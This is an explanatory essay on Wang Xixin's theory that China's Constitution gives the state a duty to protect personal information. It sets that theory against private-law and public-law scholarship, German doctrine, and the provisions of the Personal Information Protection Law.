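# Wang Xixin on the state's duty to protect personal information in China

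## The dispute over private and public protection of personal information in China

Wang Xixin (王锡锌) is a professor of constitutional and administrative law at Peking University Law School. According to his staff profile there, *WANG Xixin*, he was born in Anhui province in 1968, specialises in administrative procedure and edits the Peking University Law Journal. In the first 2021 issue of China Legal Science (中国法学), he argued that citizens' fundamental rights give the Chinese state a duty to protect their personal information. In his view, personal information law does not rest mainly on individuals enforcing private control over their data.

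Personal information here means information that identifies a living individual, alone or in combination with other information, such as a name, identity-card number, phone number, medical record or location history. By 2021 hardly any Chinese lawyer doubted that it needed legal protection, but lawyers disagreed about which branch of law should provide it. Private law governs dealings between legal equals, and the injured party enforces it by suing. Public law governs the powers and duties of the state, including the power to supervise and fine companies. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, a study of the right to personal information, sorts the scholarship of those years into a private-law camp, a public-law camp and a group that wanted the two to work together.

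### Personal information as a matter of private law

Legislation supported the private-law camp. On 28 May 2020 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the country's first Civil Code. Cheng Xiao (2020) explains in *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* that the Code has a separate book on personality rights, the rights people hold in their own person, such as those to name, likeness and reputation. One chapter of that book covers privacy and personal information. Article 1034 defines personal information, Article 1035 makes consent the normal condition for processing it, and Article 1036 lists the cases in which a processor is not liable, including reasonable acts in the public interest. Article 1037 lets individuals consult, copy and correct their information and, in some cases, have it deleted. Only Article 1039 deals specifically with public authorities, and it does little more than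 require them and their staff to keep what they learn confidential.

The chapter's title refers to a "right of privacy" but only to the "protection" of personal information. This wording follows a compromise from 2017, when the drafters of the Code's general part declined to write a "right to personal information" into Article 111. Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护*, accordingly says that the Code recognised a personality interest. In civil-law theory, an interest receives weaker protection than a right. A right has a settled boundary, and crossing it without justification is unlawful, whereas a court asked to protect an interest must first weigh the conduct complained of against other people's freedom to act.

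Wang Cheng, also of Peking University, argued that civil law should recognise a full right to personal information. His 2019 article, republished in English as Wang and Zhang's *Selection of a Model for Civil Law Protection of Personal Information* (2021), compared this model with two others, in which civil law protects personal information indirectly through other rights or protects it as an interest. He rejected both and proposed fitting a right to personal information into the existing system of personality rights, with the individual's own control at its centre. He pointed to an imbalance of power, arguing that technology had become a force alien to human beings and that the law ought to reinforce the weakest party. He also thought that Chinese legislation up to then had relied too heavily on public law and neglected private law. Two years later, Wang Xixin worried that much the same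 body of law leaned too far towards private law.

Zhang Xinbao's study of the 2017 provisions, *《民法總則》個人資訊保護條文研究*, gave less weight to the choice between "right" and "interest". Zhang argued that under either term, the law could treat personal information as a non-property attribute of the person that the individual controls, and could impose matching duties on everyone else. But Zhang conceded that criminal law had moved first and that civil remedies had so far shown little effect.

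The case law supports Zhang. A claimant in tort normally has to prove a wrongful act, harm, and a causal link between them. Under a 2014 judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, people could recover when someone harmed them by publishing their medical records, home address or similar details online, but use without consent was not enough. Zhu Ye sued the search company Baidu, which had used cookies to track Zhu's browsing and place matching advertisements. The trial court found an infringement of privacy, but the appeal court reversed, holding that the cookie data was not personal information and that tacit consent sufficed.

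### The case against private control

Two 2018 articles in the journal 法学研究 (Chinese Journal of Law) challenged the assumption that personal information belongs to the individual as a private right. Ding Xiaodong's *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (The Predicament of Private-Law Protection of Personal Information and a Way Out) began with foreign law, because Chinese advocates of a private right had claimed that the United States and Germany already recognised one. Ding found no such right in either country. The American statutes of the 1970s and later bound particular large institutions, such as federal agencies, schools and cable companies, but not ordinary people. The German census decisions protected citizens against the state. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to the *protection* of personal data, which Ding distinguished from a right to the data themselves.

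Ding then turned to how harm occurs. Someone might share a few details with a small circle. A company acquires them in the ordinary course of business, removes some identifiers and sells the result, and a third firm uses it to target the person with marketing calls. Tort law works best where one identifiable wrongdoer causes one identifiable injury. Here the injury comes from the combined actions of several firms, perhaps none of which does measurable damage alone.

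Ding argued that giving individuals a right to control their personal information against everyone would restrict too much while protecting them too little. It would make ordinary gossip unlawful, because people talk about absent third parties all the time without asking them. It would also offer weak protection, because individuals cannot manage the control they would receive. Ding cited one American survey in which 20 per cent of respondents read privacy notices most of the time, another in which 4.5 per cent always read them, and a Carnegie Mellon estimate that reading the notices of every website visited would take an American 244 hours a year. The surveys date from 2006 or earlier, but the length of later notices gives no reason to think that people read them more. These figures undermine consent as a safeguard, but they are not an argument against suits for damages by people who have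 suffered a provable loss, which Ding did not propose to abolish.

Ding therefore belongs only partly to the public-law camp. One part of Ding's remedy was to remodel private law on consumer law, giving people rights of access and correction in specific settings and letting consumer associations or prosecutors bring public-interest suits. The other part was risk regulation, in which the state requires risk assessment and security measures before harm occurs. Ding called information security a public good that the state has a responsibility to supply where citizens cannot judge the risks themselves. This is close to Wang's conclusion, but Ding based it on the nature of the risks rather than on the Constitution.

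In *个人信息保护*, Gao Fuping proposed replacing individual control with "social control". Gao started from the idea that people use personal information to present themselves to others and to find out whom they are dealing with. For example, an employer wants to know whether an applicant is honest, and a lender wants to know whether a borrower can repay. A fact about a person does not belong to that person merely because it describes them. This applies even to names, since the right to one's name prevents impersonation but does not stop a stranger from having the same name.

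Gao therefore proposed three changes. Custom and legislation should settle which uses are permissible, with consent reserved for sensitive information and risky uses. The burden of protection should move from the individual to society. Regulators should concentrate more on how organisations use data and less on its collection. Gao thought China had gone badly wrong on the first point because it was the only country whose statutes made consent a general condition for collecting and using personal information. Public bodies were already enforcing that condition, although the civil courts had not settled whether breaking it was a tort. In 2015 Shanghai's commerce regulator fined a financial information company 500,000 yuan for unlawfully collecting and using consumers' information. In 2017 the central bank's Ningbo branch fined a commercial bank's local branch 530,000 yuan for looking up personal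 information without consent.

Gao wanted data to circulate and treated individual control as an obstacle to the big-data economy, while Ding worried more about people who cannot see the risks they run. Neither said much about the state as a threat in its own right within China, though both noted that European data protection began as a response to that threat. It is also unclear who would exercise "social control". If the legislature and the regulators would, there is still the constitutional question of what obliges them to act and what limits them.

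### Fundamental rights and the German doctrine of protection

A fundamental right is a right that the constitution guarantees to citizens. It classically serves as a defensive right, which bars the state from interfering. For example, the police may not open a citizen's letters without legal authority. A defensive right is also a subjective right, meaning that its holder can personally claim it against someone, in this case the state. The holder cannot claim it against a private company that reads the same letters.

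German constitutional law closed the gap in two steps. The civil courts had ordered Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, to stop calling for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of a notorious Nazi propaganda film. Lüth complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which held in its *Lüth* judgment of 1958 that fundamental rights are primarily defensive rights against the state, but that together they also form an objective order of values, and that civil judges must interpret private law in light of that order. Lawyers call this side of fundamental rights objective law, which binds the whole legal order whether or not anyone brings a claim. It applies to private disputes through indirect effect, meaning that fundamental rights affect private parties only through legislation and its interpretation.

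Indirect effect helps only where there is a statute to interpret. The second step dealt with a legislature that does too little. In its first abortion judgment, of 25 February 1975, the Constitutional Court struck down a provision that had lifted criminal penalties for abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. It reasoned that the state must not only refrain from taking life but also protect it against unlawful interference by others. This is the leading decision on the state protection duty, the state's duty under fundamental rights to protect people against harm, including harm by private parties. The Court relied on the right to life together with Article 1(1) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, which requires all state authority to respect and protect human dignity.

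The doctrine turns a two-sided relation into a three-sided one, in which the state stands between a person at risk and the person who creates the risk. Protecting the first usually restricts the freedom of the second, so the German court normally leaves the choice of means to the legislature and intervenes only when protection falls below a minimum.

German data protection law began as a defence against the state's collection of information. In its census judgment of 15 December 1983, the Constitutional Court found parts of a planned national census unconstitutional and recognised a right to informational self-determination, a person's authority to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their own data. *信息社会背景下的信息自决权*, an article on that right in the information society, argues that this defensive design no longer suits the internet, but urges caution in extending the state's duty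 to protect personal information to relations between private parties. Ding's claim that German law never gave individuals control over their data against everyone else is therefore a fair reading of the census judgment. Fundamental rights did influence German private law, however. As Ding also recounts, the Federal Court of Justice drew on human dignity in 1954 when it recognised a general right of personality that holds against other private persons.

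Chinese scholars took up these ideas well before anyone applied them to data. The Taiwanese jurist Chen Xinmin introduced many mainland readers to the German debate on whether fundamental rights bind third parties. In 2005, Zhang Xiang, a constitutional scholar now at Peking University, published an article on the dual character of fundamental rights as subjective rights and objective law. Chen Zheng published an article on the state's duty to protect in 2008. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, Zhang Xiang (2022) used the same framework of subjective rights and objective law to coordinate private-law and public-law protection of personal information.

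Umino Atsushi warned in *憲法解釈における基本権保護義務論* that a doctrine built on the Basic Law would not necessarily fit Japanese constitutional rights. Whether it fits China depends on the text of the Chinese constitution and on who enforces it.

### The Chinese Constitution and its enforcement

The Constitution of 1982 does not mention personal information. Scholars who look for a basis turn to three articles:

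- **Article 33** lays down equality before the law and, since an amendment of 2004, contains the sentence "The state respects and safeguards human rights."
- **Article 38** makes the personal dignity of citizens inviolable and forbids insulting, defaming or falsely accusing them by any means.
- **Article 40** places the freedom and secrecy of citizens' correspondence under legal protection. No organisation or individual may infringe them on any ground, except that police or prosecutors may inspect correspondence under procedures laid down by law, for reasons of state security or criminal investigation.

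The two verbs in Article 33 are close to the German pair "respect and protect", which gives the borrowed doctrine some basis in the text. Article 40 is narrower but expressly covers private parties.

Chinese courts do not decide cases by applying the Constitution directly. They came closest in 2001, in the case of Qi Yuling, whose schoolmate had taken her name and her place at a vocational school. The Supreme People's Court advised that those responsible were civilly liable for infringing her constitutional right to education. It withdrew that advice in 2008, and its 2016 rules for drafting civil judgments forbid judges to cite the Constitution as the basis of a decision, though they may discuss its principles in their reasoning. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee hold the power to supervise the Constitution's enforcement. Chinese citizens therefore cannot bring a complaint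 like the one Lüth brought in Germany, and a constitutional duty to protect personal information has to work mainly through legislation and the agencies that carry it out.

In DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), an interview by a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, Zhou, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, recalls that a government office commissioned a research group on that legislation in 2003, which finished an expert draft in 2005. The effort lost momentum when a government reorganisation in 2008 moved responsibility to a ministry bureau. The official first draft, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), appeared in October 2020. Wang's article came out early in 2021, and the second draft, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), followed in April. The Standing Committee passed the *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021),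 the Personal Information Protection Law or PIPL, on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November.

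## Wang's argument from fundamental rights to a state duty

Wang's article in China Legal Science, 个人信息国家保护义务及展开 (roughly "The State's Duty to Protect Personal Information and Its Development"), begins with the unequal power of individuals and processors. Processors are the companies, people and public bodies that decide how to handle personal information. Wang argues that this inequality persists and that neither consent nor lawsuits between private parties correct it. Wang concludes that the Constitution gives individuals a right to have their personal information protected, which differs from a right to control it, and that only the state can satisfy this right.

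Wang developed parts of the argument in companion papers. One, written with Peng Chun of the same law school and published in the Tsinghua University Law Journal (清华法学), 2021, no. 3, dealt with the constitutional foundations of personal information law. In *个人信息权益的三层构造及保护机制*, on the "three-layer structure" of personal information interests, Wang (2021) identified what the Constitution protects and divided the work between regulators and civil courts. In *The Bundle of Personal Information Rights from the Perspective of State Protection*, Wang (2022) discussed individuals' rights against processors to know, decide, consult, copy, correct and delete.

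### A lasting imbalance of power

Private law treats the parties as equals, which is realistic for an ordinary purchase. A shopper who dislikes one shop's terms can go to another, and after the sale the two sides have little more to do with each other. A user of an online service is in a weaker position. The company writes the terms, keeps the user's information and can combine it with information from elsewhere, mostly out of the user's sight. This inequality lasts for as long as the company holds the records.

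Other scholars also start from this imbalance. In *数据权力视野下个人信息保护的趋向*, Wang Yuan used a gap in "data power" to distinguish personal information law from privacy law. On this account, privacy rules grew out of ordinary social contact between people who take part voluntarily and as equals, while personal information law deals with people who face a much stronger party. Wang Yuan therefore wanted personal information law to focus on restraining processors and rely less on giving individuals more rights.

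Unequal power alone does not make a problem constitutional, however. Employers have power over employees and landlords over tenants, and legislatures have often responded by making some contract terms compulsory, without claiming that the constitution required this. The imbalance is a reason to expect rules designed for equals to work badly. To show that the state owes people something better, Wang also needs a fundamental right.

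### Why consent and lawsuits do not correct it

Ding Xiaodong's case against consent relied largely on the fact that hardly anyone reads privacy notices. Shorter and clearer notices might partly solve that problem, but not the one Wang raises. A user who understands every line of a notice still has to accept the terms or give up the service. Users also consent at the start, before they can know what the company will infer from their information or combine it with.

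Wang Yuan added that lawmakers had taken the consent model from privacy law, along with the assumption that processing is legitimate once the processor follows fair procedures. This makes it easy to avoid asking whether the processing itself is good or bad.

Lawsuits come after something has gone wrong. Mo Yangshen (2024), in *个人信息权益侵权法保护的动态体系论*, found difficulties at every step of such a lawsuit, from identifying the damage to deciding liability, but proposed repairing tort law. Courts currently treat each element of a claim as a condition that the claimant either meets or fails. Mo would have them weigh the elements together, so that strength on one could make up for weakness on another.

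If courts followed Mo, more claimants would win, which would weaken any argument that tort law is useless here. Wang's argument does not depend on that claim. The three-layer paper keeps civil liability for cases where processing has actually damaged interests such as privacy or reputation, and has regulators take the lead while there is only a risk. A court hearing one person's claim about a leak cannot easily set security standards for the millions of other people in the same database, and until the leak happens there may be no damage to sue over.

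### A right to protection instead of a right to control

Under a right to control personal information, others may use the information only if the person it concerns agrees or an exception applies. A right to have personal information protected starts instead from whether the rules for processing it keep people safe. Suppose a hospital must report cases of an infectious disease, and a patient objects. On the control model, the report overrides the patient's right and needs a special justification. On the protection model, the patient's right covers how much information the hospital and the health authority report, who sees it, how long they keep it and whether anyone checks how they handle it.

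Chinese terminology had been moving in this direction. Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式*, recalled that Chinese lawyers at first generally spoke of a "right to personal information" (个人信息权). As commercial use of the information grew, more of them came to prefer "personal information rights and interests" or the "right to have personal information protected" (个人信息受保护权). Zhu, who opposed the change, described the newer right as indirect because it establishes that the state or the law must protect personal information but leaves the form of protection open. This suits Wang's argument because it allows the legislature to choose regulation over private lawsuits.

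The right still needs an account of what it protects, which Wang gives in the three-layer paper. Wang writes that the purpose of the law is to regulate the risks of processing and to prevent and remedy its harmful consequences, and that control is not an end in itself. At the constitutional level, Wang names four interests, all derived from fundamental rights centred on dignity and each matched to a type of risk. The examples in the table are illustrations.

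| Interest | Example of a risk |
|---|---|
| Personal autonomy (个人自治) | A shopping platform uses a profile of someone's weaknesses to steer what they buy |
| Peace of life (生活安宁) | A stream of marketing calls follows the sale of a phone number |
| Fair treatment (公正对待) | A lender turns down an applicant because of an inaccurate score |
| Information security (信息安全) | Thieves copy a poorly guarded database of identity-card numbers |

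Wang can use this list to explain why processing may wrong someone who agreed to it. The rejected loan applicant, for example, may have consented to credit scoring and still be treated unfairly. Wang can also explain why some processing without consent is harmless, which a pure control theory can accommodate only by adding exceptions.

Autonomy, the first of the four interests, fits less easily into Wang's argument because it reintroduces control. Deciding who may know what about oneself is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by autonomy. Wang and control theorists then differ mainly over what control is for. Control theorists count the loss of control as an injury in itself, whereas Wang treats control as one means of protecting autonomy, to be replaced where it does not work.

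Wang places a civil-law layer below the constitutional one. It covers privacy, reputation and related interests, which correspond to actual damage. The third layer, in administrative law, consists of individuals' rights while their information is being processed, such as access and correction, which Wang calls products of state regulation. The scheme treats the four constitutional interests as ends, and rights such as obtaining a copy of one's file as tools for pursuing them.

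### The comparison with Article 8 of the EU Charter

The best-known example of a fundamental right to protection is in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 guarantees respect for private and family life, and Article 8 separately gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Article 8 requires that data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law. It also gives people the right to access and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to oversee compliance.

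Most data about private life falls under both articles, so it is not obvious what Article 8 adds. To answer this, Cai Peiru (2021), in *欧盟法上的个人数据受保护权研究*, studied judgments of the EU's Court of Justice from 2010 to 2020 and found two stages in them. The first concerns privacy and assesses how much the data matter to the individual's personality, which marks off a private sphere from the powers of the state and the freedom of third parties. The second applies Article 8 to the processing itself, where one side holds much more power than the other, and requires it to be transparent, accurate, fair and accountable. Cai calls the first kind of protection substantive and the second procedural.

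Cai also distinguishes the two rights by what they require of the state. Privacy mainly requires it to stay out of the private sphere, while the right to data protection depends on the state to lay down uniform rules of conduct and set up supervision and remedies. This supports Wang on the main point, because it shows that a legal system can recognise a fundamental right whose main content is a duty to build institutions. Cai drew a similar lesson for China, recommending a fundamental right to have personal information protected, civil interests in personal information alongside it, and a procedural reading of the rights in the PIPL.

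The European text, however, gives more weight to individual control than Wang does. Article 8 names consent first among the grounds for processing and makes access and rectification part of the fundamental right, while Wang puts the corresponding Chinese rights in the administrative layer. The Charter also states the right expressly and a court applies it, while the Chinese right has no express text and no court to apply it.

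### From the right to the duty

Wang's derivation in the three-layer paper depends on dignity, which suggests that its constitutional basis is Article 38. That article forbids insult, defamation and false accusation, and covert profiling is none of these. Wang therefore has to read the forbidden acts as only examples of attacks on dignity. This reading is plausible, because the article also protects dignity in general terms, but the text does not require it.

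How the right follows from the Constitution's text is the least settled step in the argument, and scholars who share its conclusion have kept looking for a better justification. Zhang Xiang combined the articles on dignity and correspondence under the human-rights clause of Article 33 to derive a right to personal information aimed at the free development of personality. As late as 2025, Wu Fei, in *论作为基本权利的个人信息受保护权*, found some flaw in every existing justification of the right to protection and proposed another, based partly on the Constitution's preamble.

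If the right exists, the next step in Wang's argument relies on a doctrine that Chen Zheng set out for China in 2008. In Chen's account, the Chinese state controlled almost all of economic and social life before the reforms that started in the late 1970s. As the state withdrew, private bodies took over more and more of this activity, and some became strong enough to harm people's rights. A constitution that guarded only against the state would not protect people from this danger. Chen therefore gave the duty to protect citizens from private parties the same leading position as the defensive function of fundamental rights. Legislators would do much of the work of protection, with the active cooperation of the courts.

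Chen's article came out before most Chinese people had a smartphone, but its description fits large processors well. They are private bodies that gained power over millions of people in a field the state had largely left to the market. Wang's contribution was to treat the protection of personal information as a case of this duty, which has consequences for the design of a whole branch of law.

Li Haiping (2025) observes in *基本权利保护义务关系结构的型变* that Chinese writers have generally adopted the German three-sided relation. In *个人信息国家保护义务理论的反思与重塑*, a critical study of the state-duty theory, Li reports that the theory's supporters also classify the fundamental right as objective law and give it only indirect effect on private processors, so a company's duties come from legislation.

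A state could regulate data companies without a constitutional theory, and Ding's proposals for risk regulation did not need one. But a later legislature may drop a policy for the sake of economic growth unless the Constitution requires it to protect people, in which case it may change only the means of protection. The interests of companies and their customers can still limit how far protection goes, but they cannot justify having none.

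### What the duty requires

The state has to restrain itself as well as protect people from others. Zeng Dandan (2024), in *患者个人信息的国家保护义务*, applied both obligations to patients' information, starting, like Wang, from a right to have personal information protected. To restrain the state, Zeng called for clear principles for public authorities that process patients' data, strict limits on their powers and administrative remedies. As active measures, Zeng listed better accountability rules, a dedicated supervisory body, improved remedial procedures and the prevention of harm by third parties.

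Song Fan and Gong Xianghe (2024), in *数据权利保障之国家义务及其实现*, divided the state's obligations into three: to respect data rights by not infringing them, to protect them from infringement by third parties, and to provide relief so that people can actually enjoy them. The third obligation covers measures such as accessible complaint channels, which Zeng counts under the other two headings. The main difference is that Song and Gong treat "protection" as one of several state duties, whereas Zeng uses the word for all of them.

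Wang's companion papers focus on what the state must do. In the paper on the bundle of rights, Wang describes an obligation to "actively protect and empower individuals through institutional safeguards". An institutional safeguard is an arrangement that works whether or not a particular person complains, such as a general rule on what companies may collect. The duty also includes organising the enforcement of such rules. For risks that have not yet caused damage, the three-layer paper relies mainly on public supervision and enforcement.

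The state's duty also includes providing procedures that let people find out what a processor is doing with their information and respond to it. Wang reads individuals' statutory rights as tools that the state gives them to counterbalance processors. On this reading, people still choose whether to delete their account data, but they have that choice because the state has fulfilled a duty.

Preventing harm by third parties is the broadest task, because the risks arise at every stage of processing. A company may collect too much, a careless employee may leak the records, and a buyer may use them for fraud. Wang wants protection to cover the whole process, with regulators as the main safeguard and civil courts as a backup once someone has suffered actual damage.

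This theory has more difficulty securing restraint by the state. A state organ that collects information for policing or welfare is also a processor, and the imbalance of power between it and the individual is at least as large as with a company. An active duty to protect can add to the danger, since a state that supervises every processor may gain access to much of the information they hold. A defensive right addresses that danger more directly, so the case for regulating companies cannot replace limits on the state. Cai's version assigns state restraint to privacy and state action to data protection.

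The duty also does not fix a level of protection above the minimum. Legislators have to use ordinary political judgement to decide how large a fine should be, how many inspectors an agency needs, and which of Wang's four interests should prevail when they conflict. For example, a bank that checks its customers closely for fraud improves their security but disturbs their peace.

### An illustration: an app that demands the user's contacts

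Suppose that a weather app refuses to open until the user lets it copy their contacts. This practice was common. In November 2018 the China Consumers Association reported that a review of 100 apps had found signs of excessive data collection in 91. Contacts, location and phone numbers were among the information that apps most often took without needing it.

If the case is treated as a private dispute between the user and the developer, the user can refuse and find another weather app, which may make the same demand. If the user agrees, the developer will rely on that consent. The user still has an argument, because Article 1035 of the Civil Code requires processing to be necessary as well as consensual, and a weather forecast does not require the user's contacts. But the user would have to sue over a free app, with no measurable loss.

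Suing over the misuse of personal information may bring little money. In 2020 the Beijing Internet Court heard a claim by a man named Ling against the video app Douyin, which had suggested people he might know although the contacts on his phone were empty. The court found that Douyin had taken his name and number from other users' address books. It ordered the company to delete the information and awarded him 1,000 yuan for his loss, plus costs. The case shows that private law can provide a remedy, but few people would go to court for that sum.

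In Ling's case, the two-party picture also leaves out the people in the phone's contacts. The contact list is mostly information about them, and they have agreed to nothing. Even if the weather app's user consents freely and with full understanding, the user cannot consent on their behalf.

Under Wang's duty, the question is whether the state has done enough to stop developers from making such demands. All four interests may be at stake. The user has to hand over contacts to get a forecast, which restricts autonomy. Friends may receive marketing calls, a lender may judge the user by their contacts, and a leak would expose everyone on the list. The state needs a general rule against the practice, an agency that inspects apps without waiting for a lawsuit, and a way for users and their friends to complain.

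Chinese regulators issued such a rule in March 2021, soon after Wang's article appeared. Four agencies listed the information that 39 types of app need for their basic functions, and barred apps from refusing those functions to users who withhold anything else. The list is empty for simple utilities, including weather apps. In August the legislature put a general version of the rule into the PIPL. Article 6 limits collection to the minimum that the purpose requires, and Article 16 forbids processors from refusing a service because someone withholds consent, unless the service needs the information.

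The user of the weather app no longer has to bargain with the developer, and one successful inspection can change the app for all its users. If the developer has already leaked the user's contacts and a fraudster has used them to cheat a friend, that friend has suffered actual damage and can sue. If the agencies never inspect the app, the state has neglected its duty on Wang's account, but neither the user nor the friends can challenge that failure in a constitutional court.

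## How the duty reads the Personal Information Protection Law

The legislature passed the PIPL about half a year after Wang's article appeared, so the law's text is a test of how well his theory describes Chinese law.

### The reference to the Constitution in Article 1

Article 1 lists three purposes: protecting people's rights and interests in their personal information, regulating processing, and promoting reasonable use. It also refers to the Constitution, in words that China Justice Observer's bilingual *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) translates as "in accordance with the Constitution". Those words were added only at the third reading. On 13 August 2021 a spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drafts laws for the Standing Committee, explained the addition in a statement that Wang Qinghua quotes. The spokesperson cited the constitutional provisions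 on human rights, personal dignity and the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Four days later, the committee revising the draft gave the Standing Committee the same reason and said that some Standing Committee members, members of the public and experts had proposed the addition.

This fits Wang's thesis. The spokesperson based the law on Articles 33, 38 and 40 of the Constitution and did not mention the Civil Code. Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong (2021) still called the Code the PIPL's foundation in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用*. The phrase was also not routine in this field, as Wang Qinghua points out that neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Data Security Law contains it.

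There is no evidence, however, that Wang's article persuaded the legislators. The committee did not name its experts. Chinese scholars had looked to the Constitution for such a right since at least 2012, according to Zhao Hong's *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制* (2022), a study of notice and consent in government work. Zhang Xiang found that the drafting materials do not adequately explain the addition.

The clause also does not settle what kind of right the law serves. Wang Qinghua takes the spokesperson's explanation as evidence of the law's original meaning, but uses it to support a right centred on individual control, a kind of right that Wang Xixin rejects. When presenting the first draft to the Standing Committee in October 2020, Liu Junchen of the Legislative Affairs Commission said that the draft left room for theoretical questions still in dispute, and described notice and consent as the core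 of its processing rules.

### Regulators, platforms and civil courts

Article 11 comes closest to stating the duty Wang describes. It requires the state to set up and improve a protection system to "prevent and punish infringements". This obligation applies whether or not anyone complains, as one would expect of objective law. But Article 11 sets no minimum level of protection and gives nobody a claim if the state does too little.

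Articles 60 to 66 deal with enforcement, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, coordinates. Ministries and local departments supervise processors in their own fields. These regulators must handle complaints, test apps and publish the results. They may also inspect premises, copy records and, with the department head's approval, seize equipment. Article 64 lets them act before anyone suffers damage. If they find a substantial risk, they can summon a company's head or make the company commission an audit. These duties and powers match the role Wang gives regulators.

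A company that refuses to correct an ordinary violation can be fined up to 1 million yuan. For serious violations, the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Responsible managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan and barred from senior posts.

Charles Chao Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, describes a "twin peaks" model, in which the CAC and local agencies regulate data processors while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology focuses on app developers. The heaviest penalty came in 2022, when the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.026 billion yuan and two of its executives 1 million yuan each in connection with a cybersecurity review. The fines show how much power the regulator has, but they are weaker evidence of how it protects individuals in ordinary cases.

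Article 58 adds duties for companies that run important platforms with huge numbers of users and complex businesses. They must set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, though the article does not specify who appoints them. They must also write fair rules for businesses on the platform, stop serving those that seriously break the law, and publish regular reports. Placing heavier duties on more powerful companies fits Wang Xixin's concern with unequal power. Wang Qinghua reports that some scholars want fundamental rights to bind such platforms directly, because the platforms exercise a kind of public power. Article 58 instead binds them through legislation, which is consistent with indirect effect.

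Article 69 gives civil courts roughly the role Wang assigns them. A processor that infringes someone's rights and interests in personal information and causes damage is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. This helps claimants who cannot inspect a company's systems, but they still have to show damage. If neither their loss nor the processor's gain is easy to calculate, the court sets the compensation according to the circumstances.

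Under Article 70, prosecutors, consumer organisations specified by law and organisations designated by the CAC may sue over violations that harm many people. The legislature added consumer organisations in the last days before the vote, at the request of the China Consumers Association. Because the CAC chooses which other organisations may sue, the state keeps considerable control over this form of private enforcement.

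### Individual rights as instruments

Articles 44 to 50 contain the bundle of personal information rights. People have the right to know about, decide on, restrict and refuse the processing of their information unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. They may have their information transferred to another processor under conditions set by the CAC. Processors must explain their rules on request. When someone dies, close relatives may use some of these rights for their own legitimate interests.

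In the paper on the bundle, published in English in July 2022, Wang wrote that civil lawyers usually treat these rights as a private right of control, which "somewhat misinterprets" them. The state, Wang added, also uses the rights to regulate processors. For example, a customer who asks for a copy of their file may discover a violation that inspectors would have missed.

Wang proposes two standards for putting the rights into practice. Procedural justice requires that people can find out about the processing, take part in it and negotiate. Distributive justice requires a reasonable division of rights and obligations between individuals and processors.

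These standards can affect how a court interprets a right. Suppose a lender rejects a borrower, who then asks for a copy of their file. If the purpose of access is to let borrowers control their information, the lender could argue that it need only provide the details the borrower supplied. If the purpose is to let borrowers check the lender, the borrower has a stronger claim to the credit score and the data behind it, because the borrower needs both to challenge the decision. The court could also consider the cost to the lender, which would matter less if the borrower's right resembled ownership.

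The difference also affects enforcement. A person could normally waive a purely private right, perhaps by accepting a company's terms of service. If the right is also part of state regulation, one customer's waiver should not release the company from its duties. A regulator could act against a company that ignores access requests even if no customer sues.

Some of the law's wording supports Wang. The chapter's title refers to individuals' rights "in personal information processing activities", which Zhao takes to mean that the state grants limited powers within processing, not exclusive control. Article 47 requires processors to delete information on their own initiative, and gives individuals a right to request deletion if processors don't. The "right to decide" in Article 44 fits Wang's reading less easily. *个人信息权的内涵、逻辑与体系建构*, an article on the structure of personal information rights,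 also reads the chapter as procedural, but accepts that tort law could develop the rights to know and decide into a new kind of right.

Article 50 lets individuals sue a processor that refuses a request. The revising committee proposed this provision to the Standing Committee on 19 August 2021, the day before the vote. The individual must show a refusal but, unlike in a claim under Article 69, need not show damage. Wang's account can accommodate such suits, because the state can fulfil its duty by giving people subjective rights against processors. But if courts enforce those rights without considering their regulatory purpose, the rights will work much like the private rights that civil lawyers describe.

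### State organs as processors

Article 33 applies the law to state organs, subject to special rules. Article 34 limits their handling of personal information to what their statutory duties require, and requires them to follow the powers and procedures set by laws and administrative regulations. They must store personal information in China and carry out a security assessment before sending it abroad. Article 37 extends these rules to other organisations legally authorised to manage public affairs. Article 72 gives priority to existing statutory rules on official statistics and archives.

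State organs rarely need consent, because Article 13 waives it for processing that is necessary to perform statutory duties. Zhao defends the waiver partly by arguing that suspects could hide evidence if investigators had to ask first. Zhao also doubts that people can consent freely to an authority with power over them. Wang objects to relying on consent to companies for a similar reason, but in that case the state can provide the protection that consent does not. When a state organ processes the data, protection has to come from legal limits and other state organs.

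A state organ that does not need people's consent must still notify them. Article 35 allows exceptions when a law or administrative regulation demands confidentiality or makes notice unnecessary, or when notice would hinder the organ's duties. For example, a taxpayer who was told of an inspection might destroy the records beforehand. But the organ itself judges whether notice would hinder its work, and Zhao considers the legal control over that judgement quite loose. Article 45 also suspends the rights to consult and copy in the same circumstances, so people who receive no notice cannot find out by asking for their files.

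Some stricter limits remain. Images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security unless the person separately consents to another use. Handling sensitive information, such as biometric data, health records and people's movements, requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. Zhao finds necessity hardest to judge where collecting information is only one possible way to do a job, as with facial recognition, or where government works with companies, as it did on health codes during the Covid-19 pandemic.

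Under Article 68, if a state organ breaks the rules, its superior organ or a department responsible for protecting personal information orders it to correct the violation. The officials responsible face discipline, but the article contains no fines like those in Article 66. Article 68 also subjects regulators' staff to discipline if they neglect their duties, which is the closest the law comes to punishing a failure to protect people.

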